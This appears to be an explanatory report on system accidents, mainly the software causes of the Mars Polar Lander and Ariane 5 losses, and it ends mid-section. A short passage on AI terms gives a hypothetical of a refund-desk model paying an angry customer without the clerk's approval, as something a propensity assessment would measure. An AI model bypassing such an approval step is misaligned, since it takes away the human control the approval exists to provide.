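# Accidents without component failure: Mars Polar Lander, Ariane 5 and reused software

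## Component failure, specifications and hazards: the terms explained

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a European satellite launcher, veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. In December 1999 NASA lost Mars Polar Lander, an unmanned probe, during its descent to Mars. Investigators did not trace either loss to a broken part. As far as anyone can tell, the equipment on board was working and did roughly what its designers had specified.

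Safety engineers use the term interaction accident, or system accident, for a loss caused by the combined behaviour of components, none of which failed. They use several of the words in this definition more narrowly than most people do. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a manual on finding hazards, describes a day when rental cars brought the car ferries of coastal Washington State to a standstill. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Customers parked on the deck and switched off their engines, and when the ferries sailed, the devices disabled the cars. Nobody could drive them ashore, and the ferries stayed blocked until enough tow trucks arrived.

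A component is a part of a system with its own specification and tests. The anti-theft device and the car's engine are both components; the system here is the whole ferry service, including its boats, vehicles and crews. A specification is a written statement of what a component or system must do and under what conditions. The device's specification might be something like "disable the car if it moves while the engine is stopped". A component failure occurs when a component does not do what its own specification requires. The US Department of Defense's *Electronic Reliability Design Handbook* (1998) similarly counts an item as failed when it does not, or would not, "perform as previously specified". A device that let a thief tow the car away would have failed, but the devices on the ferry worked as specified.

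Whether something has failed also depends on the circumstances its designers assumed. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) describes a driver who brakes too late and hits the car in front. Nobody would say that the brakes failed, because no one designed them to stop a car in that distance. A condition of use is something that must be true of the surroundings for a component to behave acceptably, whether or not anyone wrote it down. For the anti-theft device, the condition was that a parked car moves only when somebody is stealing it, which is true on a street but not on a boat. An operating profile is the related idea of the range of inputs and situations a component meets in a given use, and how often it meets each. The same device can have very different operating profiles at a rental branch in a desert town and at one among islands.

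A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. In the teaching slides *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, Thomas (2013) adds that a hazard becomes an accident when combined with particular worst-case conditions in the environment. The hazard on the ferry was a deck of cars that nobody could drive. If there had been only two cars aboard and a tow truck on the quay, the crew might have lost only ten minutes. Thomas counts property damage, pollution and the loss of a mission as accidents, alongside death and injury, so the wreck of an uncrewed spacecraft qualifies.

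Leveson (2003) points out in *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* that some hazards arise without any failure, and that many failures create no hazard. A dead anti-theft device in one of the rental cars would have been a component failure, but it would have let that driver leave the boat when the other rental customers could not.

### Reliability and safety

Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification says for a given time under given conditions. Safety is the freedom of the whole system from unacceptable losses. An engineer can establish the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but Leveson argues in *A Systems-Theoretic Approach to Safety in Software-Intensive Systems* that statements about the valve's safety are meaningless unless someone specifies what plant the valve is in and what surrounds it. On this view, safety is an emergent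 property, meaning that it exists only at the level of the whole system, and a component that is safe in one system may not be safe in another.

Reliability and safety also differ when both are properties of the whole system. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of a chemical plant that is reliable but unsafe because it makes its product dependably while releasing toxic material into the surrounding area. Fail-safe designs, which switch to a harmless state when something goes wrong, can be safe but unreliable. For example, a railway signal that turned red at every minor electrical fault would repeatedly delay trains without causing a rear-end collision.

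Engineers check their work in two ways that are relevant to this difference. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, describes verification as checking whether they built the system right, and validation as checking whether they built the right system. To verify the anti-theft device, a technician pushes a parked car and sees whether it disables itself. To validate it, somebody has to ask whether a rental company operating among islands wants a car that does this. NASA guidance urges project teams to keep asking "Are we building the right product" throughout the design, when changes are still cheap. Kroll and colleagues warn, though, that both kinds of check depend on somebody having anticipated the circumstances of use. Validation would also have passed the device if nobody had thought to consider a car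 on a boat.

### What the reliability sum leaves out

The habit of looking for a broken part has a respectable mathematical basis. Take a machine that works only if every one of its parts works, which engineers call a series system. If the parts fail independently of one another, the probability that the machine works is the product of the reliabilities of its parts:

R(system) = R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ

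The Department of Defense handbook traces this formula to German work on the V-1 missile during the Second World War, and some engineers call it Lusser's law, after the reliability pioneer Robert Lusser. For 100 parts, each 99.99% reliable, the product is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.990, so the machine works about 99% of the time, less often than any of its parts. With parts that are 99.9% reliable, the figure drops to about 90%. Designers therefore have reason to use better parts, fewer parts, or spares. If either of two 99% reliable parts can do the job, both will fail only once in 10,000 uses, provided again that their failures are independent.

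The series model assumes that parts are independent and that the first failure brings the system down, according to *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. Leveson and Thomas list more conditions for studying parts separately and combining the results. Each part must operate independently and act the same alone as it does in the whole, there must be no feedback loops or other indirect interactions, and the analyst must be able to consider interactions between two parts at a time. They accept that the electromechanical systems of earlier decades met these conditions closely enough for the method to work.

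Even where all of those assumptions hold, the product measures only the probability that every part meets its specification. Suppose a ferry carries 100 of the rental cars, and each has an anti-theft device that is 99.99% reliable. The chance that all 100 devices perform as specified is about 99%, and when they do, all 100 cars are stuck on the ferry. A more reliable device or a backup device in each car would raise that probability without freeing any cars, because the calculation counts a device as successful when it immobilizes its car.

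### Perrow's system accident, and Leveson's

Missile engineers had such losses in the early years of the US ballistic missile programmes. According to Leveson's white paper, four of the Air Force's 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos within 18 months of the fleet's entering service. An Air Force manual that she quotes describes one silo where the designers had sized the elevator's counterweights only for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface to fire it, and had not considered lowering one. In a test, the crew had to bring the missile back down still full of fuel. The drive held until the last five feet, and the explosion widened the 40-foot silo to about 100 feet. The Air Force published the first military specification for "system safety" in 1962, partly in response to problems at the interfaces between parts that no single designer had noticed.

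The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "system accident" in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book prompted by the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Perrow argued that two properties together make a system prone to such accidents. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot readily see or understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part quickly changes others, leaving little room to intervene. Perrow's later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, illustrates the difference with familiar examples. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so when it fails everyone understands why. A university has many unexpected interactions but is loosely coupled, so if a teacher is absent somebody finds another. Nuclear plants have both properties, and Perrow's chart groups space missions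 with them.

According to Perrow, four things failed at Three Mile Island, one of them a newly installed safety device. The other three had failed before, and the operators could easily have handled any of the four alone. Together, the four failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse.

Perrow's system accident thus starts from at least two failures that combine in a way nobody foresaw, while Leveson's interaction accident needs none. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) notes in a footnote that working components can also interact unsafely. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Perrow uses "failure" loosely, applying it to designs, procedures and even the environment. In his sense, the rental company's choice of trigger was a failed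 design. This report uses the word more narrowly, so the device did not fail, because it met its specification, and the fault lay in what the specification required.

They also disagree about the remedy. Perrow concluded that people should abandon some systems with catastrophic potential, scale them back or redesign them completely, because added safeguards increase complexity, which creates new ways for things to go wrong. Dulac and colleagues find this too pessimistic. They object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy Perrow considers, when designers can also eliminate a hazard, simplify the system or loosen the coupling between its parts. The ferry example seems to support their view, at least for easy cases, because a switch to turn the device off during the crossing would have been enough.

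Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, applied the idea to software. Software does not wear out or crack. She argues that it is pure design, so every software error is a design error, and the methods engineers developed for random hardware wear do little against such errors. A program that contributes to an accident has usually kept running and issued the wrong command.

Leveson's evidence for this comes mostly from *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* (2004), for which she read the accident reports on five spacecraft losses and looked for common factors. They were Ariane 5, Mars Polar Lander, Mars Climate Orbiter (1999), a Milstar military satellite that its launcher left in a useless orbit (1999), and the solar observatory SOHO, with which controllers lost contact for four months in 1998. She concluded that in most cases the software and hardware operated according to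 their specifications, but their combined behaviour led to disaster. Several of the reports gave software as the cause but contained little about how its developers had come to make the error, so she drew on outside accounts where she could find them.

The five cases were chosen because software played some part in them, so they cannot show how common accidents without component failure are, among spacecraft or anywhere else. The cases also don't all fit that description equally well. The Milstar launch went wrong after an engineer entered an incorrect constant into a software file. Mars Climate Orbiter was lost because a ground program supplied thruster data in English units. According to its developers, the interface specification called for metric units, which would make this a component failure, but the journalist James Oberg reported that nobody had specified the units. Perrow considers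 component failure accidents vastly more frequent than system accidents, though his claim covers mines, dams and factories as well as computers.

Leveson's paper cites one count, by Lutz, of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft arose most often from documented requirements that differed from what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about the software's interfaces with the rest of the system. Because the errors came from only two projects and were caught before they did harm, the count provides little evidence of how often accidents happen. It does support the narrower claim that dangerous software errors tend to begin in the specification and at the interfaces.

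### Terms for AI systems

A model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a trained program that turns an input into an output. It is one component of an AI system. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it instructions, memory, tools and repeated turns. An AI pipeline combines one or more models with instructions, tools, data sources, other software and people. For example, a shop's refund desk might include a model that reads complaints, a database of orders, a payment tool and a clerk who approves large sums. A capability assessment tests what a model can do when helped to do its best, such as whether it can work out the correct refund given clear instructions and several attempts. A propensity assessment tests what the model tends to do in given situations, such as how often it pays an angry customer without waiting for the clerk. Kroll and colleagues class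 a model's benchmark scores, including those for "safety" and "alignment", as properties of a component. They consider good scores necessary but not sufficient to show that the system around the model is safe, a position they take from the literature on industrial accidents.

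## Mars Polar Lander: how the engines probably came to shut down above the ground

Mars Polar Lander left Earth on 3 January 1999 to spend 90 days studying the climate and soil near the Martian south pole. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) managed the project. It reached Mars on 3 December, apparently working normally. At 12:02 p.m. Pacific time it turned to the angle needed to enter the atmosphere, which pointed its antenna away from Earth, and the signal stopped as planned. Controllers expected it to land at 12:14 and begin transmitting 24 minutes later, but they never received another signal from it. They also received nothing from Deep Space 2, two small probes that had travelled on the same carrier craft and were due to hit the ground about 60 kilometres away.

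In JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), a Special Review Board concluded that the descent engines had probably shut down about 40 metres above the ground, because the software had stored a false landing signal a minute earlier. JPL had appointed the Board's 15 members from its own staff, other parts of NASA, industry and academia. They had not expected to be able to name a probable cause, because the lander sent no data during its descent.

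### The descent

The descent through the atmosphere was to take about five and a half minutes. A heat shield and then a parachute would remove most of the speed. At about 1,500 metres, with the lander still hanging from its parachute, three folded legs would swing out. The lander would then drop free and slow itself with 12 small engines. A radar would measure its height and speed down to about 40 metres. Below that, engine shutdown would depend on contact sensors in the legs.

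The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or their thrust could tip the lander over. Each leg carried a small magnet and a Hall effect sensor, which responds to magnetic fields. When the ground pushed the foot up, the magnet and sensor would move relative to each other, and the sensor would signal contact once the field it measured dropped below a threshold. A lander that comes down at an angle touches with one foot first, so the designers had the software cut the engines as soon as any leg signalled contact.

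This rule also meant that one false signal could cut the engines in mid-air, so the designers took precautions. The software could not stop the engines until the radar had measured an altitude of 40 metres. It needed two consecutive contact readings, 10 milliseconds apart. At 40 metres it also checked each sensor and ignored any already signalling contact.

In most tests, the jolt of the legs swinging out set off the sensors, producing a false contact signal, or transient, with a mean length of between 5 and 33 milliseconds. According to the timeline in JPL's report, the legs finished opening 4 minutes 13 seconds after entry, and the lander should have reached 40 metres at about 5 minutes 16 seconds. Any false signal would therefore have ended about a minute before the software could stop the engines.

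### The touchdown monitor, variable by variable

The part of the software that read the leg sensors, called the touchdown monitor, used six variables:

- **Touchdown Monitor** recorded whether the routine was running.
- **Current Touchdown Indicator** held the latest sensor reading, TRUE for contact and FALSE for no contact.
- **Last Touchdown Indicator** held the reading from 10 milliseconds earlier.
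- **Indicator State** became TRUE when a sensor had given two contact readings in a row.
- **Indicator Health** was GOOD or FAILED.
- **Event Enabled** determined whether the software was allowed to stop the engines.

The monitor started about 12 minutes before the lander was due at 40 metres, with Indicator State at FALSE, Indicator Health at GOOD and Event Enabled at DISABLED. From then on it repeated the steps below. They condense the Board's flow diagram, leaving out a branch for hardware errors:

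```
100 times a second, for each leg:
    Last = Current
    Current = new sensor reading
    State = FALSE          <-- added for the 2001 lander
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
        State = TRUE
    if State is TRUE, Health is GOOD and Event is ENABLED:
        stop the engines

once, when the radar measures 40 metres:
    if Last and Current are both TRUE:
        Health = FAILED
    Event = ENABLED
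```

Mars Polar Lander's software lacked the marked line, which engineers added to the software of its successor, the Mars Surveyor 2001 lander, after they had found the problem. Without it, the monitor could change Indicator State from FALSE to TRUE but not back. The variable therefore recorded whether a leg had signalled contact at any time since the monitor started, but the decision to stop the engines should have depended on whether the leg was signalling contact at that moment.

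For a leg whose false signal lasted long enough to produce two readings, the variables would have changed as follows:

| Moment | Last reading | Current reading | Indicator State | Indicator Health | Event Enabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor starts | FALSE | FALSE | FALSE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Leg swings out, first false reading | FALSE | TRUE | FALSE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| 10 milliseconds later | TRUE | TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
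| Leg has settled | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Radar measures 40 metres | FALSE | FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | ENABLED |

In the last row, all three conditions for stopping the engines hold, and the software would have issued the command on its next pass, within a hundredth of a second. The health check did not prevent this because it examined the two latest readings and not the stored Indicator State. It could detect a sensor that was stuck on, but it passed a sensor that had given a false signal a minute earlier and then stopped, and the software still used the stored false signal.

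With the added line, the monitor clears Indicator State on every pass and sets it again only if the two latest readings both show contact. The monitor therefore no longer stores the false signal once the leg settles. A real touchdown still produces two readings within 20 milliseconds, inside the 50 milliseconds allowed.

By the author's calculation, requiring more consecutive readings would have been a poor substitute for that line. A 33-millisecond transient can cover four readings, so the software would have had to wait for five. That could take up to 50 milliseconds after a real touchdown, which leaves no time to shut the engines down.

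### The odds of a false signal, and the fall

According to the Board, the software would accept a transient as a landing if the transient produced two readings. Transients shorter than 10 milliseconds could never produce two readings, those of 20 milliseconds or more always would, and anything in between depended on timing. The author calculated the probabilities below from the Board's measurements.

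Suppose a transient lasts *d* milliseconds, and the first reading to catch it comes *t* milliseconds after it begins, where *t* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The next reading comes at *t* + 10, and it catches the transient too if *t* + 10 is less than *d*. For values of *d* between 10 and 20, this happens with probability

P(two readings) = (d − 10) / 10

The best measurements came from two tests of all three legs on a 2001 lander, in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those expected on Mars. Engineers used this lander because they had already opened the legs of a Mars Polar Lander test unit many times, and the Board suspected that wear had changed their behaviour. The legs that went to Mars had opened only twice before they deployed there.

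| Test | Leg position | Transient (ms) | Probability of two readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0° | 12 | 20% |
| First | 120° | 26.5 | 100% |
| First | 240° | 7.3 | 0% |
| Second | 0° | 16 | 60% |
| Second | 120° | 12 | 20% |
| Second | 240° | 25 | 100% |

One leg is enough to stop the engines, and each test included a leg with a transient of more than 20 milliseconds. Both times, the old software would have shut the engines down however the readings happened to fall. (The Board also counted the 16-millisecond leg as a trigger. That seems slightly too definite under its own rule, but it makes no difference to the result.)

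The six probabilities average 50%. If each of Mars Polar Lander's legs independently had a 50% chance of storing a false landing, the chance that at least one did so is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. Six measurements are a small sample, and the legs may not have behaved independently. The Board also had data from earlier tests, on the test unit and on the flight legs themselves, most of which had produced transients that would have stopped the engines. Six tests showed no transient, but the Board had reason to think that the sensor or leg was faulty in those. It concluded that a false signal from at least one leg was "almost a certainty". The 88% estimate is a little lower than that phrase suggests, but it also makes a false signal likely.

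At 40 metres the lander was descending at about 13 metres per second. Martian gravity is about three-eighths of Earth's, or 3.68 metres per second squared. Ignoring the thin air, the author's estimate of the impact speed is

v = √(13² + 2 × 3.68 × 40) ≈ 21.5 metres per second

The Board gave the impact speed as 22 metres per second in one place and approximately 20 in another. The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres per second. Because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, the lander would have hit the ground with about 80 times the planned energy. It would have done so a little over two seconds after the engines stopped. A drop from about 24 metres on Earth would produce the same impact speed.

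### Why nobody caught it

The project's system-level requirements included a sentence that should have prevented the problem. Use of the touchdown data, it said, "shall not begin until 12 meters above the surface", a height that the project later changed to 40 metres. The programmers worked from a separate document, the Software Requirements Specification. Whoever transferred the touchdown requirements into it left out this sentence and kept the rest. The programmers did block the shutdown command until 40 metres, but they did not block the software from recording a landing before then. (A later section takes up whether the software met its specification.)

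Even the full sentence did not mention transients, the false signals that the legs produced when they opened. It was meant to protect against them and against failed sensors, but nobody could have learned from it that the transients occurred. The Board thought that the sentence's omission from the software specification may also explain why nobody tested for the problem. Unit tests, which check one piece of software at a time, covered only the requirements in that specification, and the sentence was also missing from the list for system testing.

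The software would have been safe if it had started reading the touchdown sensors at 40 metres, since the transients were over by then. Instead, it started several minutes before entry. Sudden changes in processor load had caused trouble on earlier projects, so the requirements called for early sampling to keep the load constant. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that the software was reading the sensors at the one moment in the descent when they were likely to be wrong.

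The project had the information that would have revealed the error. On 16 June 1997 engineers opened a landing leg in a component test and recorded the transient, but they did not recognize its importance. On 30 June a group went through the touchdown code line by line without considering the transient. The engineer responsible for the sensors, who would probably have known about it, was not at that meeting. Nobody changed the software requirements afterwards. The Board suspected that the mechanical engineers had not passed on their results in time. It also suggested that a systems engineer who did hear of them might have seen no problem, because the system-level document, though no other, ruled out using the data above 40 metres.

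The project had another chance to find the software error on 4 June 1998, when it tested leg deployment on the assembled spacecraft with the touchdown software running. The sensors gave no signal when the legs opened or when technicians pushed up on the footpads to imitate a landing, because they had been connected incorrectly as a result of an error in a wiring drawing. The technicians rewired the sensors and pushed on the footpads again, and the sensors signalled touchdown. However, the technicians did not repeat the leg deployment. According to the Board, a repeat "might have detected" the software error. The Board's caution seems right, because unless somebody had been watching the stored variable, the false signal would have had no visible effect until the software reached the simulated 40-metre point.

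Another test increased confidence in the faulty code. Engineers simulated a sensor stuck permanently on, and the software marked it as bad, ignored it and shut the engines down correctly when the other legs touched the ground. A short false signal was more dangerous than a permanent one because it ended before the software checked for faulty sensors.

After NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in September 1999, JPL assembled more than 50 senior technical experts to look for ways the landing could fail. They built a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a loss to its possible causes, and it included a premature touchdown signal, the probable cause of the loss. Lockheed Martin described the software's design and testing to them, and they had no concerns after hearing this account of how the software was meant to behave. Their final report was dated 1 December, two days before the landing.

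A lack of money and time explains part of this. JPL had asked for a lander at about half the cost of Mars Pathfinder, which had landed in 1997. Much of the development staff worked 60 hours a week for long periods, a few worked 80, and many technical areas had only one person. The Board judged that these conditions had led to a breakdown in communication between groups, which fits a case where one group knew about the transient and another wrote the code. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), which NASA's administrator had set up to examine the wider programme, estimated that the combined lander and orbiter project was underfunded by at least 30%.

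Engineers found the problem by accident during a test run on the 2001 lander. One of them pressed the button that simulated touchdown, realised it was too early and let go. Later in the run, the engines unexpectedly shut down too soon. The button had given the software a brief contact signal above 40 metres and then no signal, a sequence the planned tests had not included. Lockheed Martin had prepared a presentation on the problem by 28 January 2000, eight weeks after the loss.

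### How strong the finding is

All of this evidence comes from the ground. The lander had no telemetry (data sent back to Earth) during the descent because the project had decided early on to spend nothing on features that did not directly help it land safely. Senior managers at JPL and NASA agreed. The Board called the omission defensible for the project but indefensible for the Mars programme, which had more landers to build and could learn little from this loss.

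The Board considered 33 possible failures and rated seven of them "plausible", meaning that neither the design and testing nor the available data could exclude them. The label did not imply any particular probability. Apart from the early shutdown, the plausible failures were:

- a micrometeoroid hole in the heat shield
- loss of control because of the lander's dynamics, which engineers had only modelled approximately
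- loss of control because its centre of mass had shifted
- surface conditions beyond what the lander and both probes could withstand
- a slope, rock or soft layer that the lander alone could not survive
- the parachute or its attached shell coming down on the lander

The last three would have mattered only if the lander had reached the ground with its engines still working. If the software almost always stopped the engines at 40 metres, bad terrain or a falling parachute was very unlikely to be the cause. The Board also put the chance of the parachute and shell landing close enough to touch the lander at only about 1%, and the one crater with dangerous large-scale slopes covered only 5 to 10% of the expected landing area.

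The more serious alternative explanations are failures that could have destroyed the lander before it descended to 40 metres. The Board considered a damaging micrometeoroid impact improbable. The lander steered by pulsing its 12 engines on and off, and fuel could move between its tanks during the flight and unbalance it. Small errors in modelling these effects could have added up to a loss of control during the powered descent. The Board gave no probability for either kind of control problem.

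The two review bodies expressed their confidence differently. The Board wrote that there was "little doubt about the probable cause", but noted that it had no flight data and could not rule out other failures. Its chair repeated both points to Congress three weeks later, in Casani (2000), *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. The Independent Assessment Team wrote that there was no way to know whether the lander had reached its powered descent, but that if it had, premature shutdown was "almost certain". In its detailed account of the software, the Board came closer to the Team's wording, calling an early shutdown "likely" on the assumption that the lander was still healthy when the powered descent began.

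The leg tests and the code show what would have happened at 40 metres, but not whether the lander got that far. The evidence that it did is much weaker. The Board had to rely on its review of the heat shield, parachute, release mechanisms and other equipment, most of which had tested well or had worked on Mars Pathfinder.

The loss of the two Deep Space 2 probes complicates this explanation. They were to separate from the carrier craft before entering the atmosphere, so the lander's touchdown software could not have harmed them. Either the lander and the probes were lost for unrelated reasons on the same day, or all three losses had a common cause. If the lander had failed to separate from the carrier, for instance, the probes could not have separated either. The Board examined this possibility closely and considered it unlikely but could not exclude it. Unrelated losses would also be less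 of a coincidence than they sound, because nobody had tested a complete, powered probe by crashing it into the ground, and the Independent Assessment Team concluded that the probes had not been ready for launch.

### What Phoenix and the orbital searches added

NASA cancelled the 2001 lander after the two losses of 1999 and put the partly finished spacecraft into storage. In 2003 it selected a proposal to fly it as Phoenix, which landed on the northern plains of Mars on 25 May 2008. Grover, Cichy and Desai confirm in *Overview of the Phoenix Entry, Descent and Landing System Architecture* that the team corrected the touchdown error and added communication during the descent. Like Mars Polar Lander, Phoenix came down on 12 pulsed engines and shut them off when a leg touched the ground.

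Phoenix's landing is some evidence that the basic design was sound and that the corrected touchdown logic worked. It cannot show that the missing line of code destroyed Mars Polar Lander, because the Phoenix team changed much else. Goldstein (2013), who managed the Phoenix project, recalls in *Working With a Team of Zealots & Skeptics* that two review boards had left his team 42 actions to address weaknesses that might explain the earlier loss. He told the team that he would recommend against launching if it fixed only those problems. The team then found more than a dozen others in the landing system.

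A problem found on Phoenix bears on the possibility that the carrier never released Mars Polar Lander. Phoenix engineers tested the electrical connectors that had to pull apart at separation and found too little safety margin at the low temperatures they expected, so they increased the clearance and added heaters. The Board had accepted the connector tests on Mars Polar Lander as adequate, although its avionics reviewers noted that the connectors took considerable force to separate at room temperature and would take more in the cold. It is not clear that the two spacecraft shared the weakness. If they did, a failure to separate is somewhat more credible than the Board thought, and it would also explain why the probes were silent.

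The radar also had a dangerous fault. NASA had originally chosen this radar for Mars Polar Lander. Grover and colleagues report that in December 2006 a detailed simulation showed that, under very specific conditions, it could mistake the discarded heat shield for the ground and give an altitude 5 kilometres too low, enough to ruin the landing. The team delayed switching the radar on and modified its built-in software, finishing three months before launch. The Board had considered a similar error on Mars Polar Lander and found no evidence for it. Nobody has shown that the 1999 descent met the conditions for the fault, but the discovery is a reason to be less confident that the lander descended normally to 40 metres.

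The wreck could help settle this. A parachute lying some distance from the lander, for example, would suggest that the two had separated and the powered descent had begun. The search started on 16 December 1999 with the camera on Mars Global Surveyor, which was already in orbit. Each pixel covered 1.5 metres of ground, so the lander would have filled one or two pixels out of nearly 150 million. Three organizations studied the images and found nothing conclusive.

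In May 2005 Malin Space Science Systems, the company that operated the camera, announced a possible sighting. It had found a bright patch that resembled a parachute, and a pale dot, possibly the lander, inside a dark area that the descent engines might have swept clear of dust. If confirmed, the sighting would have been the first physical evidence of how the descent ended. The company took a sharper picture that September and withdrew the claim in *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005). What looked like a parachute was a sunlit hillside, and the dot was noise in a single pixel of the earlier image.

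In 2008, the team behind HiRISE, a camera on a newer orbiter that was sharp enough to show a lander clearly, released its pictures of the area. Lakdawalla (2008), in *Hunting for Mars Polar Lander with HiRISE*, invited volunteers to share the work of searching them. What happened to the Phoenix lander later showed how hard such a search could be. After two Martian winters, its parachute and the dark marks around its landing site were no longer visible from orbit, even though their location was known. Mars Polar Lander had been through several winters before HiRISE first searched for it, and it lay on rougher ground, probably in pieces. Lakdawalla (2012), in *Discouraging the search for Mars Polar Lander*, advised volunteers against searching individual images, because nearly everyone who reported a find had been looking at versions too coarse to show a lander.

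## Ariane 5 Flight 501: Ariane 4 software on a different trajectory

The Ariane 5 investigators had most of the kinds of evidence that the Mars Polar Lander team lacked. The launcher sent data to the ground almost until the end, and its debris fell on about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna beside the launch site at Kourou, in French Guiana. Searchers recovered the two units that had stopped working, and engineers read their memories. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed the nine-member Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, which reported within seven weeks of the accident. In its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the board considered the chain of events established beyond reasonable doubt. When engineers ran the same software on the ground with the flight's recorded trajectory, it stopped in the same way.

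### The inertial reference system and its alignment function

The inertial reference system, or SRI, measures the launcher's attitude and motion. Its computer calculates angles and velocities from the signals of accelerometers and laser gyroscopes, which sense rotation. The SRI sends these to the main computer, which steers the launcher by swivelling the nozzles of the two solid-fuel boosters and the main engine. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software, one active and the other running alongside it as a back-up. If the main computer detected that the active unit had failed, it would switch to the back-up at once, provided that the back-up was working. The SRI's design, particularly its software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4, the previous launcher.

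An inertial system tracks changes from a starting position, so it needs its initial orientation before the launcher moves. On the launch pad, the alignment function calculates this orientation by using gravity to find the vertical and the Earth's rotation to find north. The calculation assumes that the launcher is standing still at a known place. After lift-off, the function treats real motion as sensor errors, so its results are meaningless.

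Alignment nevertheless continued for about 40 seconds into the flight, because of a feature that designers had introduced for earlier Ariane models more than ten years before. On Ariane 4 the SRI entered flight mode 9 seconds before the end of the countdown, and at 5 seconds the launcher began operations that took several hours to reset. If controllers stopped the countdown between those two points, the feature let them resume it without repeating the normal alignment, which took 45 minutes or more, so they could still use a short launch window. This happened once, on Flight 33 in 1989. The designers kept alignment running for 50 seconds after the start of flight mode because the ground equipment needed that long to regain full control. If nobody stopped the countdown, the 50 seconds extended into the flight.

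Ariane 5 had a different launch preparation sequence and did not need alignment to run after lift-off, but the project kept the feature "for commonality reasons". The Inquiry Board presumed that engineers had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4 unless the change was proven necessary. The Board also doubted that any launcher should run alignment during flight, and ESA announced in *Ariane 501* (1996) that it would switch the function off after lift-off on later flights.

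### From flight mode to break-up

The Inquiry Board gave times relative to H0, the command to ignite the main engine. Lift-off came about 7 seconds later.

| Time from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 s | The SRIs enter flight mode, with alignment set to run for another 50 seconds |
| 0 s | The main engine receives its ignition command |
| about +7 s | Lift-off |
| +36.7 s | The back-up SRI stops |
| about 0.05 s later | The active SRI stops and sends diagnostic data |
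| shortly afterwards | The booster nozzles, then the main engine nozzle, swing to their extreme positions |
| about +39 s | The launcher breaks up and destroys itself |
| +47 s | Alignment would have ended |

Ariane 5 accelerated hard from the start, and its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as Ariane 4's. During alignment, the software calculated a quantity called horizontal bias (BH), which indicated how precise the alignment was and depended on the horizontal velocity that the sensors measured. The software held BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, which can represent extremely large values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.

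At 36.7 seconds BH in the back-up SRI exceeded what the integer could hold. The processor raised an exception, a signal that it could not carry out an instruction, and the program had no code there to handle it. As the specification required after any exception, the SRI reported a failure to the main computer, stored the circumstances in memory and shut its processor down. The active SRI did the same about a twentieth of a second later. The two units had separate sensors, and small differences between their readings presumably explain the gap. The main computer could not switch to the back-up, which had already stopped during the previous 72-millisecond data cycle.

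The active SRI was by then sending a diagnostic bit pattern, which the main computer interpreted as flight data showing the launcher far off course. The main computer commanded a large correction for this deviation, which had not occurred, and the launcher turned until it met the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees. Aerodynamic forces tore the boosters from the main stage. This triggered the self-destruct system, as its designers intended, at an altitude of 4 kilometres and a distance of 1 kilometre from the launch pad.

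The misread diagnostic data determined how the launcher broke up, but the mission would probably have failed anyway. The Board considered the loss inevitable once both units had stopped, because the main computer then had no correct attitude information.

Nothing in the flight depended on BH, because the alignment function had no purpose after lift-off. If the software had replaced the oversized value with 32,767 or zero, the launcher would probably have flown on normally. It would also have survived if the designers had set alignment to run for 39 seconds instead of 50, because alignment would have ended just before BH grew too large.

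### One limit, two trajectories

A toy calculation shows how the same limit can be safe on one launcher and not on the other. The Board's public report gives no values for BH, so those below are invented. In this example, BH starts at zero at lift-off and rises steadily, by 220 units a second on Ariane 4 and five times as fast (1,100 units a second) on Ariane 5.

| Seconds after lift-off | BH on Ariane 4 | BH on Ariane 5 | Largest value that fits |
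|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,200 | 11,000 | 32,767 |
| 20 | 4,400 | 22,000 | 32,767 |
| 30 | 6,600 | 33,000 | 32,767 |
| 40 | 8,800 | 44,000 | 32,767 |

On the toy Ariane 5, BH passes the limit after 32,767 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 29.8 seconds. The rates were chosen to give this result because the real SRIs stopped about 30 seconds after lift-off. On the toy Ariane 4, BH has reached only 27% of the limit when alignment ends, and it would need almost 150 seconds in total to reach the limit.

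The real BH may have used different units. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (Garlington, 1997) explains that a programmer may scale a value before storing it, so that 32,767 stands for the largest value anyone expects. Scaling does not affect the comparison, because it multiplies both columns by the same factor. The assumption of steady growth matters more. If BH grew with the square of time instead, it would reach (40/30)² ÷ 5, or about 36% of the limit, on Ariane 4. Both results agree with the Inquiry Board's finding that BH could not exceed the limit on an Ariane 4 trajectory and had an adequate margin.

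The software could therefore be used only on a launcher that did not gain horizontal velocity too quickly in its first 40 seconds of flight. Every Ariane 4 met this condition without anyone having to check it.

### Why the conversion had no protection

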